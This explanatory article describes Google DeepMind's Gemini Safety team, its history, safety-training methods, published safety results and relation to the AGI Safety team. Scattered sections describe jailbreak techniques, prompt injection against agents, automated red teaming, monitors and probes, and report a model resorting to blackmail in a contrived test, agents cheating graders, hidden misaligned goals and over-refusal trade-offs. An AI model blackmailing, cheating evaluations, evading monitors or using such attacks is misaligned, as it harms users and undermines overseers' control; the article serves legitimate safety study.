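# The Gemini Safety team at Google DeepMind: its origins, its work and its place in the company

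## How the team emerged from the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

Gemini Safety is a team at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, responsible for how safely and fairly the current Gemini models behave. In 2024 it was part of a larger unit, the AI Safety and Alignment organization, led by the computer scientist Anca Dragan, which also had a separate team working on severe harms from more advanced AI. Staff have written a good deal about that team but very little about Gemini Safety, which has no known founding date or announcement. Anyone tracing its origins has to work from company notes, staff posts and the credits of technical reports.

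Gemini is Google's family of large AI models, which handle text, code, images, audio and video. The models run Google's chatbot, first called Bard and now also called Gemini, and outside developers build on them too. Training such a model has two broad stages: pre-training, in which it learns to predict text and other data from a very large number of examples, and post-training, which makes it an assistant that follows instructions and rules. Safety training, which staff describe as Gemini Safety's job, is the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful answers while keeping the assistant useful. DeepMind was working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, years before it had a chatbot. This history explains much of the confusion about who does what at Google DeepMind.

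### The merger of April 2023

DeepMind began in London in 2010, and staff date its AGI safety team to 2016. Google's other large AI group, the Brain team, belonged to Google Research. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that people inside the company associated DeepMind with ideas that might have no direct use in Google products. Google Research, by contrast, had produced the transformer, the design behind both Bard and OpenAI's ChatGPT. DeepMind was already becoming less separate from Google by early 2023, when Alphabet, Google's parent company, stopped reporting it among its "Other Bets" and began to count it under corporate costs.

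On 20 April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told employees in a published note that the two groups would become a single unit under his leadership (Google DeepMind, 2023). He wanted greater speed, closer collaboration and simpler decisions. In a companion note published by Google, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, made Jeff Dean Google's chief scientist and put him in charge of the company's most important technical AI projects. The first of these projects was to be a series of powerful multimodal models, which work with several kinds of data at once.

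Both executives promised safe and responsible development, but neither named a team to ensure it. Hassabis announced a new Scientific Board to oversee research progress and direction. Pichai left "responsible AI" with Google Research, which now reported to James Manyika. For the next year, the builders of Google's most capable models and its responsible-AI researchers therefore worked in different parts of the company.

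Alba and Love presented the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. They also reported complaints from workers that the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT. The complaints concerned Google's rush to release generative AI products in general, so they aren't evidence about any particular safety team. Although the laboratory's longest-running safety team had formed around a future problem, the complaints show that some employees already saw chatbot safety as a current one.

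### Safety roles in the first Gemini credits

Pichai and Hassabis (2023) announced the multimodal models in *Introducing Gemini* on 6 December 2023. They presented the three sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano, as the first realization of the vision behind the merger. Bard began using a version of Gemini Pro that day, in English, in more than 170 countries and territories. Google held back Ultra, the largest model, while it completed what it called trust and safety checks, which included attacks on the model by outside testers and further post-training. Pichai and Hassabis said that Gemini had gone through the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model so far, and they credited Google Research with the adversarial testing techniques used to look for problems before release. They did not mention a team called Gemini Safety.

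The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), lists Jilin Chen as "Lead, Safety" in its credits, alongside leads for human data, tool use, evaluation and infrastructure. So by December 2023 the Gemini project treated safety as one of its own workstreams, with a person in charge. The credit doesn't show whether Chen led a standing team or coordinated people in various parts of Google.

A revised version of the report, which also covers the later Gemini Advanced chatbot, has a longer list. Chen keeps the same title. A second group of leads, for the Gemini app, now includes Andras Orban, whose area combined factuality, multimodality and safety, and Aurelien Boffy, "Co-Lead, Gemini App Safety". Harish Ganapathy, listed next to Boffy, is "Co-Lead, Gemini Safety". This may not be the first mention of the team, because a job title is weaker evidence than a team's name would be, and nearly everyone listed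 around Ganapathy has a title that begins "Gemini App", so Ganapathy's may be just a shortened form of Boffy's.

The revised report also shows that several teams shared the safety work on Gemini from the start. Another Google DeepMind team, Responsible Development and Innovation, carried out the impact assessments of the models, and Google's AI Principles team assessed products such as Gemini Advanced before launch. For the first Gemini models, Google DeepMind was also doing post-training work on requests likely to draw harmful answers, which matches the later description of Gemini Safety. It is reasonable to infer that the people doing this work became Gemini Safety, though no source confirms it.

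### The announcement of February 2024

In February 2024 Google DeepMind announced the AI Safety and Alignment organization, with Dragan as its director. Dragan is also an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley. The company told the technology news site TechCrunch that the organization combined existing teams with new ones, and that some of these teams were already building safeguards into Gemini.

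The remark about safeguards is the closest thing to an announcement of Gemini Safety. It fits the team's later description well and suggests that the work began before the organization absorbed it. But the company did not give TechCrunch the team's name, and it is unclear from the February report alone whether Gemini Safety was one of the existing teams or one of the new ones.

According to staff, the neighbouring AGI Safety and Alignment team evolved out of two older DeepMind teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, in a line of work that goes back to 2016, although TechCrunch's February report described the team as new. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary of the team's research posted on 20 August 2024, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan also wrote that the team had "evolved" since its previous update.

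The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. The name was new, and so was the place under Dragan. The team now also covered Frontier Safety, the group that tests models for dangerous capabilities and develops the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on what to do about them. The research and many of the people were older. On the question of descent the staff account is the better one, and the figures in the August post bear it out: Shah and colleagues gave the team's growth as 39% in 2023 and a further 37% in 2024 up to the time of writing. A team that began in February 2024 could not have grown by 39% the year before. (A member of the team later explained that the boundary used for the count was specific but arbitrary, and expected other boundaries to give similar numbers.)

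There is no such account of Gemini Safety's origins. The earliest known use of "Gemini Safety" as a team name came soon after the announcement, in the acknowledgements of *Gemma* (2024), the March 2024 report on a set of open models that Google built from Gemini research. The report thanks eight teams for their support. Four have Gemini in their names: the main Gemini team, Gemini Safety, and the teams for infrastructure and evaluation. The other four are Google Cloud, the Responsible AI group in Google Research, and the teams behind the software library Keras and the data-science site Kaggle. Chen and Boffy are also listed, among several dozen individuals whom the report does not assign to teams.

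That list places Gemini Safety between the Gemini project as a whole and two of the project's working units, for infrastructure and evaluation, which suggests that colleagues thought of it as part of the effort to produce Gemini. The AGI team, by contrast, grew out of a research programme that predates the models by years. The Gemini Safety team existed under its name by March 2024, and it almost certainly did not have that name before the models had theirs. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis yet called the planned models Gemini in their merger notes of April 2023, so the team took its name between those two dates. The credits of December 2023 make it likely that the work, at least, was under way by then.

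### The move of the Responsible AI teams in April 2024

The split left by the merger ended in April 2024. Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that all teams building models across Google Research and Google DeepMind would now sit in Google DeepMind. The Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move there too, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Google's central Trust and Safety team, where the company was putting more money into testing and evaluation. Pichai expected the changes to make responsibility and accountability clearer at every level.

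UKTN (2024), a British technology news site, explained the move as an attempt to create a more unified department that could build safety research into development efficiently, which agrees with Pichai's stated reason. Although its remit includes fairness, a typical concern of responsible-AI research, Gemini Safety existed before this transfer. The Gemma acknowledgements list it separately from Google Research Responsible AI, at a time when the latter still belonged to Google Research.

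Some of the people who moved may have joined Gemini Safety afterwards. Pichai did not say which teams would receive them, and the description of Dragan's organization four months later has no unit called Responsible AI. Shah and colleagues mention working with Google DeepMind's "Ethics and Responsibility teams", which were separate from their own, and the newcomers could just as well have gone there. The April note is therefore good evidence of where Google wanted its responsibility work to sit, but not of who staffed Gemini Safety.

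### Dragan's organization in August 2024

The first clear description of Gemini Safety's position comes from the neighbouring team. In their August post explaining who they were, Shah and colleagues named the other two parts of the AI Safety and Alignment organization. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) repeated the description unchanged in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the October reissue of the post.

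| Team | Task, as staff described it in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Gemini Safety | Safety training for the current Gemini models |
| AGI Safety and Alignment | Technical approaches to existential risk from AI, divided into AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety |
| Voices of All in Alignment | Alignment techniques for value and viewpoint pluralism |

"Alignment" here means getting a model to act as people intend, and "existential risk" means a risk to the survival or long-term future of humanity. Voices of All in Alignment, the pluralism team, worked on a problem the other two teams also face, which is that people intend different things. A model trained on the average preference of its raters can end up with one set of values when its users hold many. Google already faced a version of this problem with the first Gemini models, since its guidelines called for neutral answers grounded in consensus facts,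 or for several perspectives where no consensus exists. The pluralism team plausibly worked on such cases with Gemini Safety, but the staff description is a single clause without that detail.

In the description, Dragan led the whole organization and was also one of the leaders of the AGI team, with the researcher Rohin Shah, Dave Orr, and Allan Dafoe, who led work on AI governance. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was the executive sponsor. The list of leaders covers only the AGI team, not all three teams, although it comes just before the sentence about the wider organization.

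The same caution applies to the team's size. In the discussion under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a member of the AGI team estimated that the AGI team had 30 to 50 people, depending on where one draws the boundary. This excluded people working on present-day safety or on adversarial robustness, the resistance of models to deliberate attack. The count would therefore exclude Gemini Safety's staff, for whom the team member gave no number. The only person the discussion identifies as a member of Gemini Safety is an intern, the first author of a paper on weaknesses in safety training.

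Shah and colleagues also did not name a head of Gemini Safety. Dragan oversaw it as director of the organization, and whoever ran it day to day presumably reported to her. Chen, the project's safety lead in December 2023, and the safety co-leads in the revised Gemini credits are obvious candidates, but neither version of the staff post connects any of them with the job.

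## What safety training of Gemini involves

The fullest public descriptions of Gemini Safety's work come from Google DeepMind's job advertisements. *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*, a 2026 advertisement for a post in Mountain View, California, calls the team "accountable for the safety and fairness behavior" of the company's latest Gemini models. The team helps develop technology used in the Gemini app, Search and the Cloud API, through which businesses build on the models, so a flaw in the safety training can affect people who have never used the app.

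Most of the duties are technical. The team's researchers do post-training on models that take in text, images, video and audio, and on agents, which use tools to carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. They make the models more robust to attack, focusing mostly on high-stakes abuse. They also design tests to find gaps in a model's behaviour and run experiments to close them. Google DeepMind repeated this list of duties on 18 March 2026 in a notice for a post in Zurich. Its careers page, *Finding humour in AI*, has also advertised an engineering job with the team there. Google DeepMind wants the models to be safe and "maximally helpful" and to "work for everyone", a phrase that is the closest it comes in these notices to explaining what it means by fairness.

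Gemini Safety includes a Frontier Safety Mitigation team that works on high-stakes abuse, according to the job notice *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind*. In June 2026, Google DeepMind listed the team's subjects as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Its engineers write training recipes against such misuse and, according to a similar notice, also build logging and monitoring outside the model. Although Gemini Safety works on current models, it therefore deals with some of the same severe harms as the neighbouring AGI team.

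Preparing the training data is a large job, and people outside the team share it. In early 2026, Google DeepMind advertised on its job board for a *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety*, to deliver the safety data for Gemini's post-training and check that the safety tests measure the right problems. The manager would coordinate people in Mountain View, New York, London and Zurich, along with the teams that release the models. The manager would belong to a program-management team for post-training and would also look after long-term research on AGI safety.

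### From a written policy to a trained model

The basic method of safety training is standard across the industry, and Google has confirmed its main parts. It begins with a written policy, because trainers need a rule to judge whether an answer is bad. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) on its responsible AI work lists policies on child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information, among other areas.

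Trainers then collect prompts that could lead the model to break the policy, along with harmless prompts that resemble them. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" uses a violent verb but is about software, and someone who asks which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed is usually trying to avoid an accident. Without these harmless prompts, a model can learn to react to alarming words rather than harmful requests.

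For each prompt, a person or another AI model writes a good answer. This need not be a refusal: a good reply to someone in distress might offer support and a crisis line. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trainers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the good answer more probable. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. For a prompt x and a good answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimizes

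L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The sum is large when the model considers the good answer unlikely, and shrinks as the answer becomes more probable.

SFT trains the model to imitate example answers but doesn't teach it how much better one answer is than another. To measure that, trainers build a reward model, a second model that scores answers. People (or AI graders) compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores that predict their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a grader prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%; if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%.

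The third stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model now writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates what people want, so long optimization against it tends to produce answers that score well without being good. To limit this, trainers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. The scores also have to penalize needless refusals, because if only harmful answers are penalized, the model can easily get a high reward by refusing everything.

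*Gemini*, the technical report on the first models, already describes both stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback with a reward model. Google applied both to text and multimodal data, and tried to balance making the models more helpful with making them less harmful.

A model that handles ordinary harmful prompts well may still fail when someone disguises the request. Attackers may tell it to play a character who has no rules, or add strings of characters that a computer search has found to work. One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, so a model that starts to comply tends to continue. In automated red teaming, one AI model writes attacks, the model under test answers them, and a judge, often a third model, decides whether each answer breaks the policy. The attacking model can use the verdicts to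 improve its next attempts. Trainers can add the successful attacks to the next round of training, then test the model again and repeat.

Google has described a version of this for the Gemini agent in its Chrome browser. Security researchers write a varied set of attacks, and language models expand on them. Google gives priority to attacks that are broad or would do the most damage. People still do much of the searching elsewhere. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and agents. Google doesn't credit either effort to Gemini Safety, and the team's part in them is unclear.

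### Which stage does the work

SFT seems to matter more than RL for Gemini's safety. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a June 2026 research update from Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team, compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pre-training and fine-tuning on Gemini's usual SFT data. The production models had also gone through the remaining training stages. The tests covered unsafe answers to harmful prompts, refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful, decisions in difficult dilemmas and cheating on a programming task. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The two groups of models had very similar scores across the tests, which the team had not expected.

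This doesn't mean RL is unnecessary. The researchers limit the finding to Gemini and warn that it may not hold for future versions. They also don't describe a test with disguised attacks, where RL might matter more. RL may also affect the model indirectly. The answers in SFT data can come from a "teacher", an existing model whose answers the new model learns to imitate. If the teacher acquired a habit through RL, the new model can pick it up through SFT alone.

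The same team found that trainers have limited control over what a teacher model passes on to its student. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, they fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the student showed two unwanted behaviours that Gemini's own SFT also produces. It doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The student showed neither behaviour when trained on Olmo's original answers to the same prompts.

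Deleting the examples that carry the behaviour had almost no effect. The researchers dropped the 734 prompts for which either model's answer mentioned a date, and the confusion about dates remained. When they kept those prompts but used Olmo's answers, the confusion went away. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that led to role-play. Even a very small change in the data could affect it. The rate of blackmail rose in a student model that otherwise learned from Olmo's answers when the researchers added Gemini's answers to 89 safety-dataset prompts that one of the models had refused.

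These results are preliminary and cover only two peculiar behaviours, and the researchers don't yet know which features of the data cause the transfer. They still bear directly on Gemini Safety's job, because a team that wants to remove a bad behaviour probably has to supply better answers, as throwing out the bad ones may leave the behaviour in place. The team also has to test for side effects on subjects far from those of the new examples.

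### Harmful answers and wrongful refusals

Safety training can leave a model answering harmful prompts or refusing harmless ones, and reducing one kind of failure often increases the other. In a hypothetical example, a team tests a model on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, before and after a round of training.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers to 1,000 harmful prompts | 80 | 20 |
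| Wrongful refusals of 1,000 harmless prompts | 30 | 90 |

The training is a success judged by the first row, since it removes three quarters of the bad answers, but a failure judged by the second, since the model now turns away three times as many people with legitimate requests. The combined total doesn't settle the matter, because the model makes 110 mistakes both before and after training.

Real users send more harmless prompts than harmful ones. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, then 100,000 prompts contain 1,000 harmful ones and 99,000 harmless ones. The training prevents 60 bad answers but raises wrongful refusals from 2,970 to 8,910, an increase of 5,940, or 99 for each bad answer prevented. The change is worth making only if a bad answer is, on average, more than 99 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. Instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon could easily be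 that harmful, but a rude joke isn't.

The answers counted in the first row also vary in severity. If the 60 that disappeared were all mildly offensive and the 20 that remain are all dangerous, the model has hardly become safer. The clearest sign of progress would be fewer bad answers at every level of severity while wrongful refusals stay at 30, which can only be measured by running both tests.

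### Results for recent Gemini models

Google DeepMind publishes some of its safety results in model cards, short documents on each model's design and performance. The August 2026 card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, compares the new model with Gemini 3.6 Flash on automatically graded tests. On the test of the company's safety policies in text, the new model scored 1.17 percentage points higher, which is worse because lower scores are better. The company still judged the two models similar overall in safety and tone, and described the number of unjustified refusals as low.

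If the score is the share of answers that break the policies, the newer model gave about 12 more bad answers per 1,000 test prompts. Whether that is a large increase depends on the older model's rate, which can't be worked out from the difference alone. A rise from 1% to 2.17% would more than double the number of bad answers, while a rise from 20% to 21.17% would increase it by about 6%.

Automated graders also make mistakes. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (May 2026) explains that the company expects its automated scores to vary and so reviews flagged answers by hand. The reviewers found that the apparent declines in safety were overwhelmingly either false alarms or not egregious. Specialists from outside the development team also attacked the model by hand and reported their main findings to the developers. The model met the company's launch thresholds for child safety,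 which is a firmer result than a comparison with an earlier model because the thresholds are fixed.

Most of the other published figures are comparisons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), from February, reports that the scores for text and multilingual safety rose by 0.10 and 0.11 percentage points, which the company classed as non-egregious losses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), from July, reports that the model did better than Gemini 3.5 Flash on both kinds of test, with a slight decline in tone. A month later, Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse on text safety. When each model is compared only with the one before it, small losses can add up over several releases without any one card showing a large decline.

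All these scores are for finished models, so they depend on the pre-training data and other teams' post-training as well as on Gemini Safety's training. They therefore don't measure the team's own performance.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced another on 18 November. For Argon, the company also published a much longer document, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It assesses how well the safeguards against cybersecurity, chemical and biological harm resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training. It also covers cheating and overreach by the model itself. These failures may only appear over the course of a task, so a test that grades one answer to one prompt is poorly suited to finding them.

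### Training agents for long tasks

On 5 June 2026 Google DeepMind advertised for a senior scientist in Gemini Safety to "rethink" safety post-training (*Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, 2026). The company described output filtering, refusal tuning and policy guardrails as "surface-level" methods for single-turn interactions, in which a user sends one prompt and gets one answer. It said these methods are "not enough for agents that plan, act, and adapt over extended horizons".

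The notice gives little explanation, but the reasons are fairly easy to infer. An output filter checks what a model writes, but an agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable. For example, an agent told by a user to free up disk space might delete the only backup of a company's records. The delete command would be routine on another machine, and nothing in the exchange breaks a content policy.

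Refusal tuning is harder to apply to agents than to chatbots. A chatbot usually has most of the relevant information when it decides whether to answer, but an agent may accept a reasonable task and encounter a danger many steps later, such as a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions meant to take control of it (prompt injection). Stopping at that point can itself cause damage, for instance if the agent has moved only half the records from one database to another.

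Small error rates also add up. If an agent has a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of at least one such mistake in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 1% is invented, and real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows why a good score on single answers is weak evidence of how an agent will do on long tasks.

Google DeepMind wants the new scientist to develop training that makes the models "deeply safe and aligned", using RL, SFT and other methods, and to take it from research into production. The scientist would work with the AGI team to turn alignment research into practical training. The scientist would also build tests of whether training makes models safer in real use, "not just on benchmarks".

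RL is a natural candidate because trainers can reward a whole sequence of actions, including a decision to check with the user before an irreversible step. But a grader that looks only at the outcome may reward an agent that cheated to reach it. The programming task in the interpretability team's study tests for such cheating. An agent has to make an algorithm run faster, as measured by a timing script it can't edit, and an AI grader looks for any kind of cheating along the way.

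Google DeepMind is keeping the older methods. In another version of the notice, dated 10 June, it prefers candidates with experience of reward models and of safety systems outside the model. Its Chrome agent already depends partly on such systems, including a separate model that can block actions and a requirement that a person confirm payments. The new training would have to make the agent itself less likely to attempt harmful actions. As of June 2026 this was still a plan, and the person hired would have to build the team to carry it out.

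## How its work differs from that of the AGI Safety and Alignment team

The AGI Safety and Alignment team (ASAT) works on severe harms from AI more advanced than today's, while Gemini Safety works on the models people already use. Staff made this distinction in 2024, and it still explains most of what each team does. It has become less clear since then, because ASAT now does more work on current models and Gemini Safety has taken on some of the most severe harms.

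### What the AGI team works on

In 2024 the team, made up of AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety, had three main research bets, which its leaders described in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. Amplified oversight means helping people judge the work of an AI system that may know far more than they do, so that training rewards the right behaviour. Frontier safety means finding out whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to explain a model's answers from its internal computations, which could help with both testing and alignment.

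The team of 30 to 50 people had nearly doubled in size in the 20 months to August 2024, based on the growth rates of 39% and 37% that its leaders reported.

Some of the AGI team's research was unlikely to improve the next Gemini model. One example is debate, a form of amplified oversight in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that the honest side will win. In the team's early experiments, when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, debate worked much less well than giving the judge that information. When the debaters had no such advantage, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. The team thought the arguments were good but the judges were poor, so it began training better judges. A team with a model to release would probably have given up on debate at that point, but the AGI team had theoretical reasons to continue.

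Its members also have unusual freedom to choose their work. Rohin Shah said in Google DeepMind's February 2025 hiring post for the team that researchers mostly choose their own projects, if they can convince him the projects are valuable and find enough collaborators. Frontier Safety assigns somewhat more of its tasks. Shah estimated his own influence on the team's priorities at roughly 50%, but called the number completely made up. He once thought the team should work on whatever seemed most important, but by 2025 he preferred projects that Google DeepMind would eventually use or that needed a large laboratory's models and computing power.

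### Models, harms, output and publication

Gemini Safety has to deal with whichever Gemini model comes out next, while the AGI team concentrates on "much more capable future systems", as Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*. This doesn't usually mean superintelligence. A more typical target is an AI of roughly human intelligence that greatly accelerates technical progress because it has other advantages, such as speed. Their example is the honeypot evaluation, which gives a model a realistic opportunity for sabotage. They doubt that such tests matter much for current models or for superintelligence, but think they may matter for the systems in between.

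The two teams address harms that differ in kind as well as in severity. Gemini Safety handles unfair answers and needless refusals, even when they do little damage. The AGI team typically works on misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, perhaps while hiding them. Both teams work on the misuse of AI to make weapons.

Gemini Safety mainly works to change how Gemini behaves, and produces the data and tests needed to do so. The AGI team produces research, tests and plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which has 30 authors, including Dragan and Legg, sets out the team's overall approach. The team has also released tools for outside researchers, such as Gemma Scope, which helps them study the internal workings of Google's small open models.

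The AGI team publishes far more than Gemini Safety. Shah estimated in the 2025 hiring post that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had produced similar numbers of AGI safety papers in 2023 and 2024, although Anthropic probably had a much larger safety team. He called this comparison a "very dumb baseline", since it ignores quality and unpublished work. About ten AGI team members also supervised some 50 outside researchers over a year, which led to around 25 more papers. Gemini Safety has no comparable public list of papers, though Google DeepMind favours applicants with a publication record when hiring for the team.

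The Gemini Safety team's shorter publication list seems to come largely from the kind of work it does, and isn't evidence that the team does little. Work on a product's defences tends to stay inside the company whichever team does it. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that most of the AGI team's own work on mitigations (protections against dangerous uses of a model) is also unpublished.

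### The 2024 exchange on the division of labour

The most direct public argument about this division took place in the comments under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. A reader complained that the AGI team seemed to do too little of what the reader called safety practice: attacking real models, training them to resist attacks and using whatever methods work now. The reader thought this work, along with testing models, should be the team's "bread and butter".

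The reader argued for practical work partly because people who fix real problems find out quickly when an idea fails, whereas researchers had taken six years to get from the theory of debate to experiments with disappointing results. The reader also expected many methods for constraining current models to remain useful for stronger ones. A company like Google DeepMind can also study the inside of a commercial model, and the systems around it, with far more computing power than a university has.

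A member of the AGI team replied that Google DeepMind does a lot of this work, mostly in other teams, and gave Gemini Safety's automated red teaming as an example. The company seldom publishes this work because most of it involves putting existing techniques into operation, which doesn't lead to papers. The AGI team had also contributed to it. But in this person's view, most practical safety work has little to do with misalignment, and a team that did only practical work would make progress on its research about ten times more slowly. They still considered some of it worthwhile because it reveals problems nobody would otherwise have thought of and gives researchers experience in applying their ideas.

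This description of Gemini Safety's work comes from members of the AGI Safety and Alignment team, who were replying to a reader. They were well placed to know, but they were also defending their own priorities.

The person who gave the tenfold figure said it was a guess. It also applied to a team that did only practical work, whereas the reader had asked for practice and testing to be the core of the team's work. The team was already testing models for dangerous capabilities. If an hour of practical work advances AGI safety research a tenth as much as an hour of dedicated research, a team that did only practical work would progress at a tenth of its previous speed, as the reply suggested. A team that spent half its time on practical work would keep 55% of its speed (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), and one that spent a fifth would keep 82%.

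The guess also depended on how capable models were at the time. The team member would not want practical work to be the main activity "at least while models are still not that capable". As models become more like the systems the team worries about, more of that work should become relevant. If an hour of it were worth half an hour of dedicated research, even switching to it entirely would only halve the team's speed.

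By July 2026 the team had stopped avoiding work on Gemini's current priorities. Shah and Farquhar wrote that it had avoided them because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. The two now think current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research for progress on one to carry over to the other. They also expect some choices made now to affect the alignment of later models, and want to be ready if near-future Gemini models do much of the AI research.

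In the hiring post that month, Farquhar and Shah conceded that their focus on future systems had probably made them late to useful work on present ones. This supports the reader's view, though it doesn't show that the team should have made practical work its main activity in 2024. Farquhar and Shah still predict in the post that much of the work on current systems won't carry over to the dangerous ones. The two positions are compatible if the team picks practical projects that are likely to generalize, which its leaders say they try to do.

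### Projects near the boundary

The teams overlapped even in 2024. Another reply under the August post said that there were no "sharp and fast lines" between them. Most Gemini Safety projects, and several of the AGI team's, aimed at safety methods that staff could test straight away. (In February 2025 the two even shared a job listing, although the Zurich location was only for Gemini Safety.)

In one of its practical projects, the AGI team tried to steer Gemini through its activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at some point in the model, without changing the model's weights. This changes the activations from h to h + αv, where v is the vector and α sets its strength. Researchers can train a vector on a few dozen examples, so the method might one day provide a quick defence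 against a newly discovered jailbreak.

Alex Turner, a member of the AGI team, and Mark Kurzeja reported the results in January 2025. They trained steering vectors with BiDPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the first versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, steering raised scores by more than 10% and left the models' other abilities mostly intact. Then Google updated the models. Prompting the new versions to behave in the desired way worked much better than before, BiDPO no longer beat it, and the project ended. Turner called the result "largely negative" and credited Ryan Greenblatt, who had been sceptical of steering, with the better prediction. TruthfulQA may not measure truthfulness well, so the experiment is weak evidence about BiDPO in other uses.

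Both sides of the 2024 exchange could cite this experiment in support of their view. Testing on a real model exposed the weakness of an attractive idea, which is the kind of feedback the reader wanted. But a routine update was enough to remove the project's advantage, and research tied closely to the current Gemini always runs that risk.

The same reply mentioned the Gemini Safety intern, who was the first author of *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Qi and colleagues (2024) studied safety training that affects only the start of an answer. As a remedy, they trained models on answers that begin badly and then turn into a refusal. The problem is scientific, but the remedy is the kind of small change to training data that Gemini Safety could use at once. The paper is a reason not to treat the team as purely operational. But the internship doesn't show what the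 team itself published, and it is unknown whether Google adopted the remedy.

The AGI team has since had more success with probes, small classifiers that detect signs of misuse in a model's activations. In 2025 Google DeepMind advertised for staff for Applied Interpretability, a new group within the team set up to use such methods to make models safer in production. By July 2026 the team's interpretability researchers had helped add probes to Gemini's defences against misuse. Shah and Farquhar called this a complex change because probes affect many parts of the infrastructure.

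The team's newest work comes closer still to safety training. After finding that supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of Gemini's safety properties, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers planned to intervene at that stage. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes how they tried to give Gemini 3 Flash chosen traits. They trained it first on documents saying that Gemini has these traits, then on artificial conversations in which it displays them. Training on the conversations worked well, even in situations unlike the training examples. The method is hard to distinguish from Gemini Safety's, but the researchers used it in an experiment, while Gemini Safety is responsible for the model that Google releases.

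### Misuse and the Frontier Safety Framework

The two teams most clearly share responsibility for weapons-related misuse. In 2024 the AGI team's Frontier Safety group worked mainly on misuse and led development of the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists the framework's first version as 17 May 2024 and version 3.1 as 17 April 2026.

The framework sets Critical Capability Levels, which Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines as levels of ability at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The report covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Staff test models for signs that they are approaching a critical level and plan protections to match.

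The first version of the framework drew criticism for making no firm commitments. Google promised to draw up a response plan if a model crossed a warning threshold, but did not say what the plan would contain. The AGI team accepted that the framework had no commitments and said this was because the science was at an early stage. It argued that doing the work was what mattered, and pointed to tests of Gemini 1.5 that it thought were enough to rule out extreme risk. The second version, in February 2025, was clearer about the protections Google would expect at each level.

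Gemini Safety does much of the work of building those protections. Its Frontier Safety Mitigation team contributes directly to what Google DeepMind now calls the framework's "commitments". Besides training the model, the team's engineers build classifiers that detect misuse, look for attacks spread over several user sessions and penalize the accounts of persistent offenders. Google DeepMind (2025) applies protections before models reach the critical levels, so the engineers don't have to wait for a model to fail a test.

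If a future Gemini could help someone make a biological weapon, the AGI team would probably help determine how much assistance the model could give, and Gemini Safety would work on preventing the model from giving it. The split isn't exact. Shah and Farquhar wrote that a huge number of Google teams now contribute to frontier safety, and that the AGI team also helps develop mitigations, though "less centrally" than it assesses risks.

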